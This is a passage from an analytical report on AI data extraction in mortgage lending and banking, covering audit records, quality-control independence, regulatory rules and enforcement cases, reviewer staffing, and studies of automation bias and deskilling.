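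A fall in income defects after a lender installs an extractor is therefore weak evidence that the extractor works. Over the same months the lender may have trained its underwriters or lent to fewer self-employed borrowers.

### Records that would identify the cause

To trace a wrong income, the lender needs five records for each field: the original extracted value, its confidence score, the version of the model, what the reviewer did, and where on the page the value came from. It should also keep the value that finally reached the underwriting software. Suppose the payslip shows 3,450 and the loan record shows 8,450:

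| What the records show | Where the error began | Check that failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor returned 8,450 with a score of 0.99, and nobody reviewed it | Extraction | Confidence threshold |
| The extractor returned 8,450 with a score of 0.62, and a reviewer confirmed it | Extraction | Human review |
| The extractor returned 3,450, and a reviewer changed it to 8,450 | Human review | Second approval, if any |
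| The reviewer accepted 3,450, but the underwriting software received 8,450 | Transfer between systems | Comparison before submission |

All four loans would have the same defect, but retraining reviewers would help with only two of them. Recording where an error began separately from which check missed it also lets a lender attribute the error to both the extractor and the reviewer when both failed.

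The location on the page shows whether the extractor misread the right number or copied the wrong one. The model version, which should include the prompt and OCR software, lets the lender look for other loans with the same problem. If one of 30 sampled loans has a year-to-date total in place of monthly pay, the lender can pull every loan with that payslip layout and model version into its next discretionary sample, because those loans are the most likely to share the error.

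This works only if the lender keeps the records for every loan, because it can't know in advance which ones it will need. Fannie Mae requires lenders to keep quality control records for at least three years, and that is a sensible minimum for these records too.

### Rules on lenders' use of AI

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both have rules on AI, but these concern governance more than accuracy. ABA Banking Journal's *Freddie Mac issues guidelines for AI use by mortgage companies* (2025) reports that Freddie Mac added a framework for AI and machine learning to its guide. According to Lee's *Fannie Mae establishes new AI governance guidelines*, Freddie Mac's framework has applied since March 2026 and Fannie Mae's since 6 August.

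Fannie Mae's letter *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders to have policies for measuring and managing AI risks, and a named owner who reviews those policies at least once a year. Lenders must hold their vendors to equally protective standards. If Fannie Mae asks, a lender must promptly disclose what types of AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. The April version of the letter sets no accuracy target for extracted data and doesn't list what to record for each field. *Selling Policy Communications* shows that Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October 2026.

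TRUE, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, has published a list that is more specific than the April letter and goes further. As National Mortgage Professional reports in *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline*, TRUE argues that lenders need evidence of where each extracted value came from, how it was independently validated, whether a user changed it, and how it reached the lender's main system. This is still good advice, because a lender without such records would struggle to show that its safeguards work.

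### When quality control uses the same extractor

Suppose a lender's quality control team saves time by running the sampled payslips through the same extractor that read them before closing. The extractor misreads the smudged 3 as an 8 again, and the loan passes because the new value of 8,450 matches the one in the loan record, which came from the same extractor.

Fannie Mae's *D1-1-02, Lender Quality Control Staffing and Outsourcing of the Quality Control Process* (2026) requires quality control employees to be independent of production. If the rules on independence apply only to staff, two entirely separate teams can still rely on the same software. An older version of Fannie Mae's rules for reviews before closing included a warning that data tools alone were no substitute for full-file reviews. The current version still requires these reviews but omits the warning.

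The effect on the defect rate can be large. A lender that samples 360 loans a year would have about 5.4 wrong incomes among them at the 1.5% error rate. This table uses the overlap between models and the re-keying detection rate assumed in earlier sections:

| How quality control reads the payslip | Wrong incomes found per year | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same extractor, which repeats every error | 0 | 0% |
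| Different model, which repeats 40% of the errors | 3.2 | 0.9% |
| Blind re-keying, which catches 87.5% | 4.7 | 1.3% |

The least independent method makes the results look best, which creates a conflict of interest for a vendor that sells both products and for any manager judged by the defect rate. The 40% figure may also be too low, because the remaining errors have already passed a confidence threshold or a reviewer, and the same pages may be hard for a second model to read.

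Buying the second product from another company doesn't guarantee independence, since both may use the same OCR software or language model. The lender should ask each vendor which ones it uses.

Outsourcing the reviews leaves the same problem. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* tells lenders to recheck 10% of their quality control vendor's work each month for missed or incorrect findings. If the vendor reviews 30 loans a month, the lender rechecks three. If 1.5% of loans had a wrong income, the recheck would include one about once every two years, so it would rarely expose a vendor whose software repeats the lender's errors.

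Blind re-keying of gross monthly income, closing bank balance and date of birth in all 30 sampled loans would avoid most of this. At the $0.73 per field assumed earlier, it would cost about $66 a month. A different model could also read the income in all 300 loans. This would find about 2.7 wrong incomes a month, compared with about 0.4 from re-keying the sample, and would leave staff around ten mismatches to settle. The lender would still need to re-key the random sample to find errors that both models make.

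## What do regulators require of file checks, and what have they penalised?

Fannie Mae tells mortgage lenders what share of their loans to re-examine. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also expects firms to test their customer files, but its latest findings give no sample size. The enforcement cases below mostly concern customer information that banks lacked, hadn't verified or didn't use, and the failures often continued after the banks had learned of them. The regulator didn't blame software for misreading a document in any of these cases, so they apply to data extraction only by analogy.

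### How a bank builds and checks a customer file

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Nationwide, a British building society, sets out what UK rules require when a company applies for a bank account. The bank must identify the company, verify its identity and find out what the account is for. It must also gather information about the business and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank uses this information to assess the risk of money laundering, and must make further checks, known as enhanced due diligence, if the risk is higher. It then has to compare the company's transactions with what it knows about the business, and keep the file up to date.

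An extraction error can do harm long after the account opens. If a company's form gives expected deposits of £2,000 a month and the extractor returns £20,000, deposits of £15,000 may look normal. Errors in identity fields can last even longer, because UK rules don't require a bank to verify a customer's identity again if the first check was satisfactory and the bank has no reason to doubt the evidence. A misread date of birth could stay in the record for as long as the customer keeps the account.

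Large banks usually check these files in several layers:

| Layer | Who does it | Example in a bank that uses an extractor |
|---|---|---|
| First-line check | Staff who open the account | Compare an owner's date of birth with the passport |
| Quality assurance | Colleagues who re-examine completed files | Re-key a sample of dates of birth, including auto-accepted ones |
| Compliance testing (second line) | The compliance department | Test whether the review procedure meets the bank's legal duties and whether staff follow it |
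| Internal audit (third line) | Auditors who report to the board | Repeat some of the earlier tests to see whether they find the errors |

Internal audit needs checking too. The FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, ordered a bank to make its internal audit independent, test transactions and set up quality assurance that included reviewing the auditors' working papers.

Extra layers of checking add little if the same people carry out more than one of them. The FCA's *Firms' customer due diligence processes and controls* describes a 2025 review of firms including wholesale banks, asset managers and non-bank lenders. At one firm, the staff who took on customers also did the second-line checks on them. Some firms gave little detail about how they checked quality. Others had no version control for their documentation, so they couldn't show what anyone had reviewed or changed. A bank that overwrites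 its old prompts and thresholds would have the same problem explaining why a field had skipped review a year earlier.

Outsourcing can leave a bank responsible for checks that it doesn't understand. Regulation Tomorrow's *Asset management and alternative firms' financial crime controls* (2026) reports FCA findings on asset managers and similar firms. Around 40% of them outsourced some of their financial crime compliance, and only 36% of those had full oversight of it, so about a quarter of all the firms relied on outside work they didn't fully oversee. Some couldn't explain how the outsourced customer due diligence worked. A bank is in much the same position if it buys an extractor and can't explain how the extractor decides which fields to accept.

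### What it takes for a field to pass

Quality assurance can pass a wrong file if the test is too easy. For the expected deposits of £2,000 that the extractor returned as £20,000, the result depends on what the tester asks:

| Question | What the tester examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the field filled? | The record | Passes |
| Does the value match the document? | The application form | Fails |
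| Does other evidence support it? | The company's accounts or past bank statements | Fails |
| Does the bank use it? | The risk rating and transaction monitoring | Passes, but the bank is using the wrong figure |

Regulators have criticised banks for missing fields, for values without supporting evidence and for values that nobody used. Al Rayan Bank lacked supporting evidence. According to Finance Magnates' *Two-Thirds of FCA's AML Fines Trace Back to Outdated Customer Records* (AML is anti-money laundering), in a sample of 50 files the bank hadn't verified the source of funds for 82% of customers or the source of wealth for 96%. It took on a wealthy businessman whose money supposedly came from property, without independent evidence such as proof of ownership or income. If an extractor had copied his stated source of wealth correctly, the field would have passed a check that it was filled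 in and matched the form, even though the bank had no independent evidence for it.

A sample of 50 was large enough to reveal a failure this common. If the files were chosen at random, the true share of customers with unverified funds was probably between about 69% and 90%. But 50 files are too few to show that a process is sound. Even if every file had passed, the upper limit on the share with a fault would still be about 6% under the 3/n rule.

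Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* describes allegations that Shinhan, another bank, asked customers about their expected activity but neither used nor validated the answers. Instead, it allegedly set each customer's baseline from their early transactions, so someone who laundered large sums from the first week could make those sums look normal. A review that only counted completed fields would have missed this. To find it, a tester would have to trace an answer from the form to the risk rating.

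A signature can be just as uninformative. Money Laundering News' *ICBC Agrees to Two Consent Orders for Alleged BSA/AML Deficiencies* (2024) describes a case at the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, where an employee was supposed to countersign a compliance certificate from each banking customer. In August 2015, a senior employee learned that some countersignatures were missing and asked a relationship manager who had left the bank to add them with 2014 dates. The consent order alleged that the backdating broke New York's rules on books and records, although ICBC said the forms never entered its customer files. A tester who looked only for a signature and a plausible date would have passed the forms. Software that logs each approval when it happens makes backdating harder.

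### Nationwide's incomplete records

The FCA fined Nationwide £44,078,500 in December 2025 for weaknesses that lasted from October 2016 to July 2021. The fine would have been nearly £63 million without a discount for settling. It also covered weak transaction monitoring and the use of personal accounts for business, so it wasn't a penalty for bad customer files alone.

The FCA found three faults in the files, the first of which was missing accounts. In May 2019, Nationwide's internal auditors examined the data behind its new system for rating customers' risk and concluded that the controls over data quality needed "significant improvement". The number of records differed between systems, and nobody was properly overseeing the quality of the data passing between them. As a result, 44,957 accounts had never reached the risk-rating tool. Nationwide had added most of them by late 2019.

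Sampling accounts in the tool couldn't have revealed this, because the missing accounts weren't in the tool. The bank had to compare the number of records in each system. A lender that uses an extractor needs the same check. If 10,000 payslips arrive and the database holds 9,960 incomes, the missing 40 won't appear in the review queue or in a sample of auto-accepted fields.

From July 2019, Nationwide also asked more questions of new customers and of existing ones who wanted another product, but the answers didn't affect customers' risk ratings until April 2021. This covered 888,618 people in the year to March 2020, about 5% of its customers. Their answers went into a database that some investigators could see, but didn't reach the risk-rating system until August 2020.

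Finally, many older files were incomplete. By September 2022, after the period covered by the fine, Nationwide had updated the identity records of 190,000 customers, but the records of another 110,000 active customers still had gaps. Nationwide also needed fuller information on about 830,000 customers as a priority, because some might be high-risk. It thought the remaining 15 million or so were unlikely to be high-risk, but it still had to check this.

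These gaps helped to hide risky customers. In October 2020, consultants told Nationwide that its count of just over 2,000 high-risk customers was "exceptionally low" for a customer base of about 18 million. After improving its tool, Nationwide identified over 18,000 other potentially high-risk customers, about one in every 1,000 customers, though it confirmed only some of them. A random sample of 300 files would probably have missed them all, with only a 26% chance of including even one.

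### Faults that banks already knew about

The FCA wrote to Nationwide in April 2015 about weaknesses in how it identified high-risk customers. Nationwide replied that a new system was under way, but that system wasn't fully operational until early 2019. When it announced the fine, the FCA said Nationwide knew about the weaknesses and worked on improvements but didn't fix them in time.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, also faults banks for correcting problems too slowly. In a 2024 order, the OCC found that a bank hadn't made acceptable progress in correcting a deficiency in its customer due diligence (CDD).

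The FCA found the online bank Monzo's risk assessments inadequate and fined it £21 million. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AML Update* (2025), Monzo had noted in internal reviews that knowing customers' occupations and planned account use could help it assess their risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya comments that Monzo failed to meet even the most basic customer due diligence obligations.

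A lender that samples its auto-accepted fields needs a plan for dealing with the errors it finds. If a sample shows that 18% of the values from a new form are wrong and the system still accepts them six months later, the sample becomes evidence that the lender knew about the errors. Sampling is still better than not sampling, even though this risk gives managers a reason to avoid it, because a lender that never checks has no evidence that its controls work. The FCA also lists firms' failure to explain their quality control as poor practice.

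The case closest to auto-acceptance concerns alerts about suspicious activity. The law firm Willkie (2026) reports that the OCC criticised the bank CFSB for an automated system that closed "a very high percentage" of alerts, including some that the bank should have investigated further. The OCC also found CFSB's customer due diligence ineffective because the bank didn't understand some customers' businesses, and ordered it to appoint a compliance committee. Staff shortages can also leave alerts uninvestigated, as with the alert caps at U.S. Bank described in the next section.

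When software closes an alert or accepts an extracted field, no person reviews it. But closing an alert means judging whether behaviour is suspicious, while accepting a field means trusting that software copied a value correctly. CFSB's case suggests that a regulator will look at what automation lets through, but it doesn't show what error rate a regulator would tolerate in extracted data.

The lack of extraction cases may only reflect slow enforcement. Finance Magnates notes that most violations in its analysis took place more than a decade before the final notices. Any penalties for errors by today's language models could be years away.

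### US guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued new guidance for US banks on managing models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It replaces guidance from 2011, and the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering systems. The new guidance covers development, testing, validation, monitoring and vendor products. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

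The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that reads payslips. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A confidence classifier such as ExtractConf seems to fit this definition, but simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't. The guidance could therefore cover a bank's confidence score but not the extracted value or the rule that checks whether a payslip adds up.

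The guidance isn't enforceable even where it applies, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that they can still criticise a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance's exclusion of generative AI therefore doesn't protect a bank whose extractor fills its customer files with errors, because the bank must still meet its CDD obligations.

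The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, but had not yet done so by 9 July 2026, when Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) discussed the plan. For now, the federal guidance on models doesn't specify how many extracted fields a person at a bank should read, or how well.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

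Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

Article 14 sets the modest goal of making reviewers aware of automation bias, and doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. A bank could warn its reviewers about this bias, give them a button to reject values and still have a team that misses most rule errors, as the workers in Beck and colleagues' study did. A record of how many seeded errors reviewers catch would be better evidence that the oversight works.

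These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but have been postponed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They were still a draft in late July 2026, when Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) called them the reference text for classification decisions.

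### Is document extraction high-risk?

Whether the EU AI Act treats a data extraction system as high-risk depends mainly on what the bank does with the data. The Act classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to assess people's creditworthiness or give them credit scores. According to the European Commission, this includes systems used for mortgages but not those that assess only companies. Systems used only against money laundering also fall outside the credit category, so extracting a passport number for customer due diligence wouldn't normally be high-risk. It may be if the same system also helps to assess the customer's creditworthiness.

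Human review of the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. But the provider can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment. One of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what an extractor does when it reads a payslip.

A lender still can't assume that its extractor is exempt. The Commission treats several connected AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. If an extractor passes an applicant's income to an AI credit-scoring system, the combination is probably high-risk, even though the extractor would be exempt on its own.

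The Commission's closest examples concern public benefits. It would exempt a chatbot that tells a case handler facts such as an applicant's age, and a system that summarises medical reports. In both, the case handler must review the information before deciding. A loan officer who checks a pre-filled income against the payslip is in a similar position. Income that is accepted automatically fits these examples poorly, because nobody has to review it.

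| Use of the extractor | Likely position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Reads passport details only for CDD | Outside the credit category |
| Reads the accounts of a company that wants a loan | Outside the credit category |
| Shows income to a loan officer, who must check it against the payslip | In the credit category but probably exempt |
| Passes auto-accepted income to an AI credit-scoring system | Probably high-risk |

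The case is harder when a lender feeds automatically accepted income figures into a fixed affordability rule. The rule isn't AI, so the extractor may be the only AI system involved. The Act lists the extractor's task as an example of low risk, but misreading 3,450 as 8,450 can change whether the applicant gets the loan. The exemptions are for systems that don't materially influence the outcome, and the Commission wants them interpreted narrowly. A cautious lender would treat this use as high-risk unless a person checks the income.

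The Commission says in its guidelines that a system probably does more than a narrow procedural task if it scores or ranks input data, or labels it as more or less useful for human assessment. The guidelines don't discuss confidence scores for extracted data. A provider could argue that such a score measures only how well the software read the page and doesn't assess the applicant. But the score also determines which facts a person will check, so a regulator might disagree.

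A provider also loses the exemption if its system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation or reliability. Copying gross pay from a payslip probably isn't profiling, but using a year of bank deposits to predict whether a self-employed applicant's income will stay stable probably is, even if the prediction appears on the same screen as the extracted fields.

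The Act treats forgery detection more leniently. A system whose main purpose is to detect forged payslips or bank statements falls outside the credit category, even if the lender also uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A lender could therefore face stricter rules for software that reads a payslip than for software that checks whether the payslip is genuine, although either could lead to a rejected application.

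Providers decide whether an exemption applies, subject to supervision by the authorities. According to Secure Privacy, they have to document that assessment and make an entry in a public database. A bank can also take on the provider's obligations if it takes a general extractor that isn't classed as high-risk and changes its intended purpose to assessing creditworthiness. A sales contract that calls the extractor a simple data-entry tool wouldn't be enough to rule that out.

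## What happens to review staff as automation rises?

When software accepts more fields, a lender needs fewer reviewers, and those who stay get harder work. A team sized for 95% coverage has only a quarter of the people it would need at 80%, so a modest drop in extraction performance can overwhelm it.

### When coverage falls after staff have left

Suppose the 10,000 files in the running example, containing 200,000 fields, arrive every week. A reviewer who works 6.5 productive hours a day and spends just under a minute on each field can check about 400 fields a day, or 2,000 a week.

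| Coverage | Fields sent to review each week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 10 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 5 |

Raising coverage from 80% to 95% cuts the queue by three-quarters, so the lender might let 15 of its 20 reviewers go. If coverage then falls back to 80%, the queue quadruples to 40,000 fields a week. The remaining five reviewers can clear only 10,000 of them, so the backlog grows by 30,000 a week. If hiring and training take 12 weeks, the backlog reaches 360,000 fields. A team of 20 could then only keep up with new files, and a team of 25 would need another 36 weeks to clear the backlog.

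The same loss of coverage increases the review queue by a larger percentage when coverage is high. Losing one percentage point adds 5% to the queue at 80% coverage but 20% at 95%.

A new form can easily cause such a loss. If the lender sends every field from an unfamiliar form to a person, a form that supplies 5% of all fields nearly doubles the queue, from 10,000 to 19,500, and one that supplies 16% quadruples it. A large payroll provider redesigning its payslip could have this effect.

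The lender can make applicants wait, make reviewers work faster or lower the threshold so that more fields skip review. If five reviewers tried to check all 40,000 fields, they would have less than 15 seconds for each. Lowering the threshold is probably the most tempting choice because it shortens the queue immediately.

### Less than ten seconds a field

A daily quota can leave too little time for review even when the queue is under control. Suppose a reviewer must complete 120 files a day and check all 20 fields in each. That is 2,400 fields in 6.5 hours (23,400 seconds), or 9.75 seconds a field. If opening each file and finding the right pages takes 30 seconds, 8.25 seconds a field are left. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of ten self-employed applicants has less than 8 seconds a field for the other 110 files, not counting the time to open them.

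The workers tested by Beck and colleagues spent far longer, an average of 48 seconds on each of the later emissions tables, and still missed most errors that broke a rule. Payslips are usually simpler than emissions tables, so this doesn't show how long a payslip field needs. Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure more directly and found that pathology experts relied slightly more on the AI when they had a time limit.

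Fast checking can be good value when errors cost little. The $0.50 per review assumed so far pays for roughly a minute of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. At that rate, a 9.75-second review would cost about 8 cents. In the running example, 14% of queued fields are wrong. If an error costs $25 and a one-minute review catches 70% of errors, the faster review is better value if it catches more than 58%. For income, where an error costs $500, it must catch more than 69.4%. A lender should therefore set a separate time allowance for each kind of field.

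A quota counted in files also becomes harder to meet when coverage falls. At 95% coverage, a reviewer with 120 files checks an average of one field per file and has 195 seconds for it. At 80%, the reviewer checks an average of four fields per file and has 49 seconds for each field. The reviewer's reported output stays the same, so a manager who looks only at completed files won't see the change.

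Workload has also come up in enforcement against banks. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, describes a FinCEN case in which analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day, which would allow 3.9 minutes for each in a 6.5-hour day. The bank's compliance officer didn't sufficiently consider the risk before reducing the number of alerts that analysts reviewed, and FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully failed to report suspicious activity. The case doesn't show that 3.9 minutes is too short, because some alerts may take only a moment to dismiss.

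### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited its money-laundering alerts for years because it had too few investigators. Those alerts were about customers' transactions, not data extracted from documents, but a lender short of reviewers could similarly limit how many extracted fields it flags for review.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, describes how the limits worked. Monitoring software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank had the software produce a fixed number of alerts rather than investigate every score above a level that indicated risk. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

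The bank also ran 22 rules to detect particular patterns, and capped the number of alerts from the six that usually produced the most. For wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. The June 2013 report flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, and fewer than 100 received an investigative review.

Staff had warned about this early on. A 2005 document described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". In December 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that reports of suspicious activity were on course to be 47% higher than in 2007, while staff numbers had risen by only 15.6%. The officer got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators. In 2012 it had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

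The bank had good evidence that the limits were too strict. From at least 2007, investigators examined samples of activity that fell just short of triggering an alert. In 2009, they had tested 47 items by October and reported 17 of them as suspicious (36%, though the officer's memo gives 26%). In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests said that 30% to 80% of sampled alerts had led to a report over the past year, depending on the rule. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the average at 50%.

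Some staff wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank didn't have enough people. In April 2012, it stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers found this way would eventually trigger an ordinary alert, but this claim rested on a small sample in which fewer than half had done so. The U.S. Department of Justice says the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the resources to deal with.

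An anti-money-laundering officer who joined in July 2012 ordered the bank to stop fixing the number of scored alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the fixed number with score thresholds chosen to produce about the same 500 alerts a month. A lender could likewise choose a confidence threshold to suit its staff numbers and present it as a measure of risk. The caps on rules lasted until 2014, the year an OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank began asking about them.

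The bank later re-examined transactions, mostly from six-month periods. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports to alert limits and notes that a review of the remaining years would have found many more.

In February 2018, the parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million. FinCEN set a $185 million penalty, which the forfeiture partly covered, and the OCC (2018) imposed a $75 million penalty. The cases also involved unmonitored money transfers and late reports about a customer who ran an illegal payday lending scheme, so these sums were not for the alert caps alone. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

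By 2018, the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. That was about seven times the number of investigators it had in 2012, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs.

For a lender, the closest equivalent to the cancelled tests is sampling the auto-accepted fields that score just above the threshold. An overstretched manager has an incentive to cut this sampling, because it takes reviewers' time and can create more work for them.

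### Bainbridge on skill and practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. Those people may then get too little practice to do their work well, because physical skills deteriorate without use and knowledge is harder to recall when it is used less often. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where an operator might suddenly have to take control after months of watching a machine.

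Bainbridge reported concern that automated systems were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The problem can go unnoticed while a plant's operators still remember how to run it by hand. A lender could face the same problem when its experienced underwriters retire. A new reviewer who has seen only difficult payslips may not know what an ordinary one looks like, and may never have worked out an income without a suggested figure.

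The comparison with a plant is limited, because reviewers still read documents all day. In the example above, each reviewer checks 2,000 fields a week whether the team has 20 people or five. Reviewers in a smaller team may even get more practice with difficult cases. If 100 payslips in a foreign currency arrive each week and all go to review, each reviewer's share rises from five to 20 when the team shrinks from 20 people to five. Reviewers are more likely to lose skills that pre-filled review no longer requires, such as finding the right figure on a page or deciding which payments count as income.

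### The colonoscopy study and its critics

The most prominent recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether doctors had the AI's help. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

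The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate of adenomas, and more often male, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

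In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points to workload as a possible explanation. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, so the true increase was probably larger. If tired doctors missed more growths, the study is a warning about quotas as much as lost skill. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

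A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
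| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the only statistically significant improvement was among less experienced doctors while they were using AI. Their detection after the AI was removed wasn't clearly better or worse than at the start. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

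The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using AI. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI, which fits a change of habit. A reviewer who checks pre-filled fields every day and occasionally has to read a page unaided is in a situation more like that of the Polish doctors.

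*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. All of this research tested doctors, so it can't show whether, or how quickly, a bank's reviewers would lose skill.

### Could fewer reviewers do better work?

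Losing practice at one task can free people to improve at another. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter responding to the Polish study. A doctor with AI help in spotting growths might concentrate on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

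A lender could likewise spend some of its savings on training a smaller team. Reviewers with fewer easy fields to check would also have more time for difficult incomes. Whether this leaves fewer errors depends on why coverage rose. The table compares the original 85% coverage with two ways of reaching 95%. The better extractor is an invented example that gets 3,000 of the 200,000 fields wrong instead of 6,000.

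| | Errors in unread fields | Errors left at 70% detection | Errors left at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original extractor, 85% coverage | 1,700 | 2,990 | 1,915 |
| Original extractor, lower threshold, 95% coverage | 3,800 | 4,460 | 3,910 |
| Better extractor, 95% coverage | 1,900 | 2,230 | 1,955 |

With a better extractor, a small expert team does much better than the original team did at a 70% detection rate, and it reads a third as many fields. But if the lender has only lowered its confidence threshold, 3,800 errors would remain even with perfect reviewers, which is more than ordinary reviewers left at 85% coverage.

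A cut in staff is therefore weak evidence that automation works. An announcement that AI will replace reviewers is only a plan, and an actual cut may have another cause. If applications fall by 30%, a lender with 80% coverage needs 14 reviewers instead of 20, with no change in its software. It would also need 14 if applications held steady and coverage rose to 86%. The two cases differ in the number of fields reviewed per file, which stays at 4 in the first and falls to 2.8 in the second. The lender also has to check that errors haven't risen and that the work hasn't moved to a contractor.

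### Spare capacity that keeps people in practice

A lender that needs five reviewers at 95% coverage could employ ten. Together they could check 20,000 fields a week, enough to review every field from a new form that supplied 5% of all fields.

In ordinary weeks, the other five could re-key auto-accepted incomes without seeing the machine's values. In the student experiment described earlier, re-keying took about 45% longer than checking. At that rate, they could re-key nearly 7,000 of the 10,000 incomes. If 1% were wrong and re-keying caught 87.5% of those, they would find about 60 wrong incomes a week. At $500 per error, this would save about $30,000 and cost about $5,000 in reviewers' time, so the reserve would pay for itself even if no new form arrived.

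Re-keying would also provide regular unaided practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Manual practice is safer for lenders than for plants, because a keyer's mistake normally shows up as a mismatch before the value enters the records. Everyone should take turns, including the reviewers who normally work on the queue. They should also see which of their answers were wrong. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback.

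Copying incomes won't preserve every skill, so reviewers also need to work out some complicated incomes from the documents before they see the extractor's answer. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors should maintain their competence after training. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work without AI and separate measurements of performance with and without it. A lender could compare how many seeded errors reviewers catch in pre-filled fields with how accurately they fill in blank ones. If reviewers catch fewer errors but still fill in blank fields as accurately as before, they have probably become less careful about checking suggestions. If both results fall, fatigue or lost skill is more likely.

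The lender should then base its staffing on these measurements. If $Q$ is the number of fields sent to review each day, $t$ the time per field at which reviewers reach the required detection rate, and $H$ the productive time per reviewer, the number of reviewers needed is

$$N = \frac{Q \times t}{H}$$

A lender that reviews 2,000 fields a day at 58.5 seconds each needs five reviewers. If tests with seeded errors show that reviewers need 75 seconds per field to reach the required rate, the number rises to 6.4, so the lender needs seven, not counting any reserve.

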